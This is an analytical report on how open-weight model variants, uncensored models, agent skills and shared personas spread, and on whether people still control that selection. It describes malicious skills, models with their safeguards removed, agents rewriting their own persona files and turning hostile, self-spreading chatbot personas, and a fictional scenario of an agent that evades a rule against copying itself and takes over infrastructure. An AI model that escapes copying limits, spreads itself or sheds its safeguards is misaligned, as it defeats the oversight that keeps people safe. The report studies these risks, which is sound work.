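Downloads of ClawHub skills are much less concentrated than downloads on Hugging Face, where a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. The top 1% of ClawHub skills had 21% of the registry's 62 million downloads, and half of all skills had at least 515 each. A flaw in one skill would therefore usually reach a smaller share of users than a flaw in a leading base model, but an assessor would have to check many more skills to cover most of what people use.

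Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action. They found at least one in 85% of the skills, including running system commands in 58% and using the network in 57%. A match in the text doesn't prove that a skill is dangerous or that an agent ever performs the action. But there was little visible sign that other users had reviewed the skills, since 78% had neither a star nor a comment.

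ClawHub also runs three automated scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge a sample from a pool of 276 skills. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The pool was small and included only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

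Some skills are deliberately harmful. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites records of 335 malicious skills on ClawHub, often with professional documentation and harmless-looking names. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that another marketplace, SkillHub, rates skills on six qualities, including security, while a third, SkillsMP, provides no evaluation data.

### Moltbook and the question of who was acting

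Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Agents debated their own consciousness, posted manifestos against humanity and appeared to found a religion about crustaceans. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

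Much of this activity was less autonomous than it looked. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents, and the journalists of 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt one at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

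CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.2. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomous activity and values above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

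The percentages are rough. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that agents under close human direction returned first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous-looking agents jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people re-engaged, which conflicts with the first explanation. Neither the content of the posts nor the profiles of the agents' owners was associated with the timing categories, so neither provides independent support for them.

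An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following a person's instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people wrote the files, mainly SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, that set Moltbook agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. The timing of a post can suggest whether someone prompted it, but it can't show who wrote the agent's character. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarises evidence that behaviour depended mostly on SOUL.md and hardly at all on other agents' reactions. It also notes that agents allowed to edit their own SOUL.md sometimes did, and that some drifted in personality or became hostile.

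One of Li's six themes shows how a shared file can affect many agents at once. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of content used the phrase "my human" or similar language about an agent's owner. Moltbook's skill file included a suggestion to share something "you helped your human with today". Li attributes the theme to that file. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare agents with and without the file.

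### Personas that users copied between chatbots

People were sharing personas before Moltbook opened. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to describe a wave of similar chatbot characters that began in earnest in April 2025. The characters' messages were about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Most of the characters seemed to have started in GPT-4o, and users often moved them to other models.

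Users shared two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out this sort of character in any chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of one particular character, which let someone restore it later or on another model. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half produced such a character, even on GPT-5. The accounts came from people who chose to post publicly, so they can't show how common the practice was.

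Lopez compares the characters to parasites because many encouraged their users to spread them and reinforced false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the character is more like a symptom. If so, a persona's friendliness is poor evidence that its template is harmless, since it can still encourage people to spread a damaging text. The essay predicted that themes needed for copying, such as a desire for continuity, would last, while decorative ones, such as spirals, would be less stable.

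Experiments give that prediction mixed support. *Mind Viruses* (2026) evolved texts that spread between AI agents and identified recurring themes by hand. The themes included persistence, but also resonance, waves and frequencies, which seemed mostly unrelated to what the texts were about. Such language may help the texts get copied, or models may just tend to produce it.

A persona can also get into a model's weights if enough text about it ends up in training data. "Sydney" was the character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) used the system prompt "You are Sydney" to elicit the persona in 12 models from five developers. Their versions may not closely match the original, because the models also learned from what other people wrote about Sydney. Lopez found that many of the 2025 manifestos were explicitly meant to influence future models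 through their training data.

### Agents that revise their own templates

In all these cases, people did at least some of the editing. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and skills.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent and let it modify its own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead:

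1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

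After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%, although the underlying model's weights never changed. The system had added, for example, better editing tools and a step that made several attempts and chose the best. Versions without the archive of earlier agents, or without the ability to improve the agent that makes the changes, did worse. Keeping weaker agents helped because some led to better ones later.

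The improvements also worked with other models. The agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent on the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%.

The researchers chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites this as a reason not to treat the system as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but warn that if a test omits safety, repeated selection on it could make misalignment worse. Later systems have changed other parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides selection with a measure based on whole family branches. According to *Hyper Algorithm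 Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

In *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent revises its template while playing a Pokémon game. At regular intervals, the model behind the agent also acts as a "Refiner". It reads the record of recent play and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or making no progress towards a goal. It then rewrites the system prompt, the specialised sub-agents, the skills and the memory, and the game continues from the same point.

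With Continual Harness, Gemini 3 Pro typically reached every milestone in Pokémon Emerald for $130, compared with 98% for $215 with a minimal, fixed template. The weaker Flash-Lite reached only 3% to 13% of milestones with Continual Harness, down from 20%. A template can therefore be too complicated for a weaker model, which limits people's ability to reuse templates with smaller open-weight models.

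Control over the success criterion is more divided here. The researchers chose the game, the milestones and the kinds of failure to look for. But the Refiner had no access to the milestone schedule, so during a run the model itself assessed what had gone wrong and selected which changes to keep. The system revises a single template instead of keeping an archive of competing agents, though the researchers could load that template into a later run to give that run a head start.

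The researchers then extended the method to the weights of Gemma-4, an open-weight model. A separate model scored Gemma's play, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better actions where the scores were low, and Gemma trained on the corrections while the template kept changing. Gemma made steady progress in Pokémon Red. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites this work as a reason to treat prompts, memories and tools, as well as adapters and merges, as heritable.

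### An early scenario and what has happened since

Well before OpenClaw, some people expected template-sharing to become a risk. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), a fictional scenario shared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, describes an open-source community that publishes and refines agent templates. Thousands of specialised agents appear, along with marketplaces that send them work. One group then builds a template that improves itself to raise its average benchmark score. It gets around a rule against copying itself, spreads to other servers and eventually takes control of most technical infrastructure.

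The early part of the story matches real developments well. People share templates in large numbers, skill marketplaces exist, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores to improve agents, much as the fictional group's template does. However, Zhang and colleagues ran their system in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, whereas the fictional developers connected theirs to a public network of agents. People also still wrote, installed and started most of what spread on ClawHub and Moltbook.

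The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented at the time that open-source models weren't smart enough to start such a self-improving ecosystem, and that the best systems would probably always be in the big labs. The best models are still closed, but open-weight models now trail the public frontier by months, which weakens his first objection. The scenario also allowed for the possibility that interest in agents might fade. ClawHub's growth slowed sharply after the spring, to a net gain of about 2,900 skills between 22 June and 14 July, but 97.5% of the skills listed in June were still there in July.

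## Finding out which variants spread and who chooses them

An assessor can list Model M's 400 known variants in an afternoon. Finding out which ones people use takes longer, because many people make choices after the developer releases the model and before a user asks it anything, and each of them sees only part of what the others did.

### From the developer to the user

Suppose the receptionist at a dental surgery uses a booking assistant that runs on a variant of M. M's developer chose to publish a model of M's size. A fine-tuner chose to build a customer-service variant from it. A converter, someone who turns models into smaller or more convenient formats, made a 4-bit copy. The copy appeared on the first page of Hugging Face's search results, and the variant ranked above competing models on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score. An inference provider, a company that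 runs models for paying customers, began offering the variant. The firm that built the assistant picked it as the cheapest model that passed the firm's tests. The receptionist chose only the assistant and has probably never heard of M.

| Selector | What they can observe | What they tend to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Test results, training costs and rivals' releases | Ability, publicity and sales of related services |
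| Fine-tuner | A parent's size, licence, test scores and popularity | A capable parent that their hardware can handle |
| Converter | New uploads, download counts and users' requests | Models that many people want to run on their own machines |
| Hosting platform | Searches, downloads, likes and complaints | Models that attract activity, within the site's rules |
| Leaderboard operator | Answers to a fixed set of test questions | High scores on those questions |
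| Inference provider, or a router that passes requests to several providers | Demand, speed, errors and running costs | Models that are cheap to run and that customers ask for |
| Application builder | Price, ease of installation and results on one task | A model that does the task with little extra work |
| User | The answers and the price of the product | Useful or agreeable answers |

Nobody in the table has to check a variant's safety before choosing it. A platform may act on a complaint, and a careful firm may test for harmful answers, but a variant can also reach the receptionist because it is cheap, fast and easy to install. The last column is partly guesswork because researchers have studied some of these groups much more than others.

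Hosting platforms influence which variants spread by ranking and removing models. Hugging Face ranks models by a "trending score", which Laufer and colleagues found in the data it stores for each model. Removal rules also influence where models are hosted. *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models for harmful services, describes a shift from the hosting site Civitai to other sites around the time Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025. Users re-uploaded 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

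Users' preferences are harder to observe because most use leaves no public record. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an AI Forensics investigation, monitored requests to apps on Hugging Face. It found that 73% were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The investigation concerned abusive imagery, so these shares don't describe the platform's users in general, but they do show a demand that download counts don't reveal.

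### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues used the parent tags on Hugging Face to draw family trees of models, which give the best view of what fine-tuners choose. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The researchers also collected each model's card, which is the description its maker writes, and the structured information on its page, such as its licence, languages and task.

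They then measured how closely relatives resemble one another. They left out merges, which have several parents, and also adapters and quantized copies, which rarely have offspring. For each remaining model they made a list of numbers, one for each common term. A number is high if the term appears often on that model's page and rarely on others. They compared two lists, v₁ and v₂, by the cosine of the angle between them:

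similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The result is 1 for pages that use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 for pages with no terms in common.

Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent (siblings) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would have its own errors and the two would differ from each other by both sets. Siblings can only be closer to each other if their makers tend to make the same changes.

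Language labels give a simple example. Suppose M's page lists English, German and French, and two fine-tuners each list only English. Laufer and colleagues measure such a change as

change = 1 − (languages on both lists / languages on either list)

Each child differs from M by 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while the siblings differ from each other by 0. This pattern is common. Base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list only one or a few, usually including English.

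Licences also changed between parent and child in 15% of the 320,065 pairs with a recorded licence, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms. Its most frequent replacements are the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which don't restrict what people use a model for. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, and Laufer and colleagues suspect that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. M's licence forbids harmful use, but someone who finds a distant descendant of M may see no mention of that restriction.

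A variant's model card is on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of variants have cards that include phrases such as "automatically generated". An assessor will therefore often find the least information about the most heavily modified variants.

The study's main limitation is that all these traits come from metadata and model cards. The researchers didn't run the models or compare their weights. A model labelled English-only may still be able to speak German, and a short card doesn't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The drift towards permissive licences is therefore not evidence that models are becoming more willing to comply with such requests. The trees also omit any relationship that a model's maker didn't record.

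The drift that Laufer and colleagues measured is not evidence of selection, because they counted the changes that makers introduced, whether or not anyone then used the result. Software may account for some of the resemblance between siblings, since the automatic wording appears in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantized copies. To show selection, a study would have to find that variants with a certain trait attract more downloads or more offspring. *Learning From the Best* (2026) comes closer by looking for features that go with popularity on Hugging Face. It links 28 features to downloads and 29 to likes, and nearly all the links remain when extreme cases are removed. But a link between good documentation and downloads, for example, could arise because well-known companies have both.

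### Abilities that come from a few founders

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it, whether or not they are useful. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) looks for this pattern in Laufer and colleagues' records by tracking one ability, handling images together with text.

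Fine-tuners hardly ever gave a text model the ability to work with images. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 (0.2%) were labeled for image-and-text tasks. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes with that label, 1,005 (94.5%) came from a parent that already had it. Merging and quantization added the ability even less often.

When developers fine-tuned one image-and-text model to make another, they often started from the same few parent models. The most common, donut-base from the South Korean company Naver, accounted for 28.2% of recorded cases, and the top three together accounted for 48.9%. Their share was largest early on and shrank as developers released more image-and-text models.

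About 60% of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent. Many of these were presumably new models from large developers, but lineage on Hugging Face is self-reported, so a derived model appears to be original if its maker leaves the field blank. The labels also describe what a model is for, which doesn't prove that it does the job well.

The result probably applies to other abilities that are expensive to add. The first good open-weight model with such an ability is especially important because its flaws can spread to most later models with that ability. For example, an assessor should worry more about M's hidden faults if M were the first model of its size to control laboratory equipment than if it were one of ten.

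Refusals are a different case because makers can easily remove them from almost any model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models on Hugging Face, 61% of whom had published only one, so watching a few founders would miss most of this activity.

### Where the downloads go

Family trees show which models people build on, but a model can have many descendants and few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instead uses Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

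The main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old. Otherwise, old models would dominate the figures, because forgotten software keeps downloading them. For example, hardly anyone uses the tiny model OPT-125M, but the automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download it repeatedly.

To measure concentration, the researchers used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market:

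HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first developer's share of downloads, s₂ the second's, and so on. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.25 if four developers have a quarter each. Squaring the shares makes large developers count for much more than small ones.

Downloads became less concentrated among a few developers, then more so again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion then drew in thousands of hobbyists, who published adapters for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which together had 14% of downloads in the last year of the data. China's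 share of downloads, at 17.1%, passed that of the United States for the first time.

How concentrated use appears depends a lot on what one counts. Among models created in that last year, the ten most popular had only about 13% of downloads, while the ten most popular developers had about 53%. The developers' shares imply an HHI of roughly 0.05, about the same as for 20 developers of equal size and far from a monopoly. In the older survey, 1.5% of models had 99.2% of all downloads. That is extremely concentrated, but 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face is still tens of thousands.

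These shares credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, and many of the most successful uploaders don't train models at all. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of recent downloads. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, well ahead of DeepSeek's 9.6%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also counts downloads a second way, by tracing each model's recorded parents back to the earliest ancestor and crediting that ancestor's developer. An assessor needs both counts, because the group that repackages a model decides which file people get, while the original developer is responsible for most of what is in it.

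Converters have become important because models are now too large for most people's machines. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few people with powerful hardware raised the mean. M has 30 billion weights, so the typical downloader can't run it unless someone shrinks it.

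The researchers also recorded how people had made the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models had 12.2% of these models' downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024, while merges had only 1.3%. On these figures, an assessor with limited time should test M's quantized copies first, even though merging may produce the strangest mixtures of traits. The records stop in August 2025, so the proportions may have changed since.

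### How common uncensored variants are

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for models without their original safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is roughly 0.2% of the three million models on the platform. The proportion among chatbots must be higher, since many of the platform's models only classify images, transcribe speech or do other jobs that don't involve refusals.

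10a Labs found more by searching for 55 terms in several languages and having GPT-5 sort the results. Its collection covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges. On average, converters had repackaged each original 2.4 times. Counting files therefore gives a much higher total than counting originals, and an assessor comparing two surveys should check which method each one used.

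Makers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had automated most of the work. Much of the distribution is concentrated in three accounts, which made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, which made 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

Uncensored models' share of downloads would be a better measure of their importance than the number of models, but nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Only 7.9% had more than 10,000, so a small share of very popular models pulls up the average. The definition of "uncensored" also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a widely used base model that had not been modified to remove safeguards. These figures aren't enough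 to calculate uncensored models' share of all downloads.

The uncensored variant of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face's trending list in October had about 23% as many downloads as the base model. A variant that reaches the trending list is not typical, but this one shows that a category with only 0.2% of the models can draw far more downloads within a popular family than that percentage suggests.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with both good and bad possible uses. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Most of this growth came before the jump in the supply of models and coincided with the development of Ollama, a program and model library that lets people install a model with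 one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

Matching dates don't prove that Ollama caused the growth, but the popularity of the Dolphin models supports the idea. They powered 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to their inclusion in Ollama's library. If application builders mostly take what is easy to install, thousands of additional uncensored models may have less effect than one new entry in a popular library.

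Commercial providers can also affect which variants are available to everyone else. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored variant of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator for its own service, and converters then published 73 copies of it.

### A few base models and one main host

Open-weight AI is decentralised in the sense that anyone can publish a variant and nobody can recall one. But evidence on downloads and on which models variants are built on shows that many variants start from a few base models, a few converters supply a large share of the files, and most of the exchange happens on one platform. One organisation's decision at any of these points can affect a great many users.

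Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy the Hugging Face platform for $12.93 billion. On 4 December the deal was still awaiting regulators' approval and was planned to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder. He said developers would be free to choose their models, software frameworks, cloud companies and chips, and wouldn't have to use Nvidia's hardware. The pledge doesn't mention search results, the trending score or recommendations, so Hugging Face could keep it and still make some models much easier to find than others.

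Nvidia would have an interest in how Hugging Face ranks models. It has released more than 500 models on the site and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data, so it would be ranking its own models against those of its competitors. It also profits when people run models that work best on its chips. There is no evidence that Nvidia plans to change the rankings. Hugging Face can already change them, but the purchase would add a motive to do so.

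The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department's concern is competition, but the case also matters to safety assessors, because an owner that can promote its own models could also promote variants that pass safety tests. Huang's announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve.

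The concentration gives Hugging Face some influence over which variants spread, but it doesn't restore the control that a developer gives up on publication. Hugging Face can make an uncensored variant of M hard to find, though it can't remove copies kept elsewhere. Its influence is greatest over people who take whatever appears first, which probably includes most of the businesses that would build a slightly careless variant into a product.

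### What to record for Model M

The assessor should start a record for M's family soon after release and update it every month. A single snapshot can't show whether a variant is spreading or fading, and models that disappear from a platform will be missing from later snapshots.

| What to record | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Each variant's parent, maker and method | Tags and model cards, with a note where they are missing | Shows which flaws a variant may have inherited |
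| Downloads per month | Hosting platforms | Shows whether a variant is gaining or losing ground |
| Number of descendants, and their downloads | Family trees on the platform | Shows whether other makers build on the variant |
| Copies in other formats and places | Converters' accounts, Ollama and other hosts | Finds use that one platform's count misses |
| Products that offer the variant by default | Providers' menus and public code | Finds people who use the variant without choosing it |
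| Licence and documentation, compared with M's | The variant's page | Shows which warnings users no longer see |
| Whether the maker removed refusals | The variant's name and description, then a test | Separates deliberate removal from accidental weakening |

Suppose M's family had a million downloads last month. M itself had 300,000, and one converter's three quantized copies had 350,000. The customer-service variant and its copies had 150,000, thirty uncensored variants had 120,000, and everything else had 80,000. The uncensored variants are 7.5% of the family's 400 variants but have 12% of its downloads. The converter's copies were downloaded more than M itself, so the assessor should test those three files before the hundreds of variants that share the last 80,000 downloads.

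These numbers still measure downloads, which can differ greatly from use. Hugging Face's internal records count at most one download per user, per model, per day. Under that rule, a test server that fetches M every working day adds about 20 downloads a month, although nobody reads its output. A company that downloads M once and serves 100,000 customers from the copy adds one. Outside assessors work from the public figures, which are noisier than these internal records.

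*Learning From the Best* also warns that download counts mix people's own downloads with automatic calls from scripts and applications. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) suggests that some researchers may use Hugging Face to track versions of their own work, which could also distort the counts. Neither an automatic call nor a researcher's download of their own model means that another person has chosen it.

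Other sources also have gaps. OpenRouter publishes rankings based on the requests it routes, which are closer to real use. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that its users and models are a limited selection, and that its figures favour models that people can't reach through another provider. Likes take little effort to give and reflect enthusiasm at one moment. Mentions in public code leave out private companies, which may be the largest users.

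The assessor should therefore keep the different counts separate rather than adding them together. A variant of M that ranks high in downloads, on providers' menus and in applications' default settings is almost certainly in wide use. If it ranks high only in downloads, the assessor should first check whether an automated test is downloading it repeatedly.

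## Judging whether people still control the selection

The record of Model M's family shows which variants are gaining downloads, but not whether people control the process. Even when a person chooses every copy, the overall result can be one that nobody wanted. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether AI is evolving by natural selection, and for open-weight models the argument depends on what "control" means when thousands of people are choosing.

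### Three conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970 and later reduced them to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
3. Differing reproduction: some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.

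M's family meets all three conditions. Its 400 variants differ, a fine-tune keeps most of its parent's knowledge and flaws, and a few variants have far more copies and descendants than the rest. Agent templates also meet the conditions, as do many things people don't worry about. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists languages, musical genres and car designs as examples.

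Hendrycks also gives a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must be part of the reason some individuals leave more copies. This matters for M because a variant can spread for reasons unrelated to its safety. If a popular converter happens to pick a slightly careless variant, carelessness becomes more common even though no one selected for it.

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions can be met whether variation comes from random errors or from engineers, and whether people or blind natural processes decide what reproduces. A dog breeder who keeps only the gentlest puppies meets them, and so does a drought that kills all but the hardiest plants. An assessor who finds that the conditions are met can therefore conclude that traits can become more common over generations, but not which traits will or who or what is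 selecting them.

### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will mostly determine which AI agents spread. He expects companies, armies and individuals to adapt agents to their own purposes, creating variation. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy, modify and imitate what works. Some agents will then spread further than others because they are cheaper or more capable, or merely appear useful.

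Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but the second can also break the law when doing so is advantageous. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker restrictions to outperform the others and companies to copy the more successful agents. After many rounds of copying, the most influential agents would be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others.

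An AI so charming that people protest its removal counts as selfish in this sense, whether or not it has any intentions. GPT-4o is a fairly close real example, because users protested its removal until OpenAI restored it.

Hendrycks responds to the objection that people select AI systems, which would make the process artificial selection, like breeding. He argues that competitive pressure leaves people little real choice. A manager who picks the most competitive agent gets the same result as natural selection would have produced, and one who picks a safer agent may lose to a competitor who doesn't. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

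Hendrycks's argument overstates how much control people lose to competition. Competition makes some choices harder, but people can still make them, and a law can make the unsafe option less attractive to every competitor at once. Hendrycks himself proposes regulation. His argument also rests on analogies and an invented story about future agents, with no measurements of how strongly selection acts on present ones.

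According to Hendrycks, selection would be weak if adaptation were slow, if there were few different agents, or if there were little competition. A closed model with one provider and a handful of versions comes close to meeting the second condition. An open-weight family such as M's meets none of them, since anyone can make a new variant in a day and hundreds are available.

### Domestication and ferality

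In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that he uses this broad definition of natural selection to start his argument, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Wild animals are mostly selfish because staying alive and gathering resources help them reproduce in almost any surroundings. Domestic animals, however, reproduce when it suits their breeders, and people have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient.

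Boudry and Friederich apply a test from biology based on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which individuals reproduce, and it "goes feral" when it regains that control. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. By this test, M's variants are domesticated because a person makes and uploads each one.

An AI system can be domesticated, meaning that people control its selection, and still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could develop an AI system to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of its reproduction. Someone who uploads an uncensored variant of M is also acting as a breeder. The test covers only who does the selecting, so an assessor still has to find out which traits they select for.

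Boudry and Friederich also use a framework of Godfrey-Smith's in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Typical Darwinian evolution proceeds by small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI development often involves large changes that engineers plan, and ideas move freely between lineages. M's family differs from the typical case in both ways, because fine-tuners aim for particular skills and a merge combines separate branches.

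However, makers foresee changes only in the traits they think about. Some makers weaken a model's refusals by accident when they plan only to add a skill. People can therefore closely direct the abilities of a family of variants while barely directing its safety.

M's selectors fit what Charles Darwin called "unconscious selection", which he placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection, better than they fit either extreme. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals or plants without planning to change the breed. An engineer who picks the cheapest variant that passes a test is doing this, as is a converter who compresses whatever is popular. Boudry and Friederich concede that market competition can add up to outcomes that no participant intended, and the same must apply to a hosting platform where most of the goods are free.

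### The dispute over open weights

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, appeared in *PNAS* on 20 April 2026. Its breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and its ecosystem scenario to going feral. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish copying in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone designing them in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

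*Evolvable AI* objects that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, it says that sharing open weights and agent templates "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying and modification then take few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed.

Boudry quotes another passage on how later selectors can undo the work of the first. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and adversaries may select for offensive ability. The invented invoice template lost its approval step this way.

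*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that selecting AI systems for cognitive ability, as developers do, might make them harder to control, whereas breeding animals for traits such as appearance or yield did not. It also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. It concludes that people must keep centralised control of AI reproduction, and that this control must be "absolute and complete", a standard no open-weight release can meet.

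Boudry answered in an essay, a version of which ran in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that people can still control selection when many of them do it separately. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the separate, often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, without a central programme, and they remained domesticated. A variety of selectors might even make AI safer, since people with different aims are less likely to push every lineage towards the same selfish type.

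Boudry treats malicious selectors the same way. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from people seeking profit. If somebody selects a variant of M for its skill at fraud, calling the variant "selfish" distracts from the person who selected it.

On cognitive ability, Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak for an agent that can send emails and run code, because a chess program acts only on a chessboard. Boudry also argues that deception puts AI systems at a disadvantage because labs respond by retraining them. This is a good argument about centralised deployment, but it is weaker for open weights because people can keep using and building on the old version.

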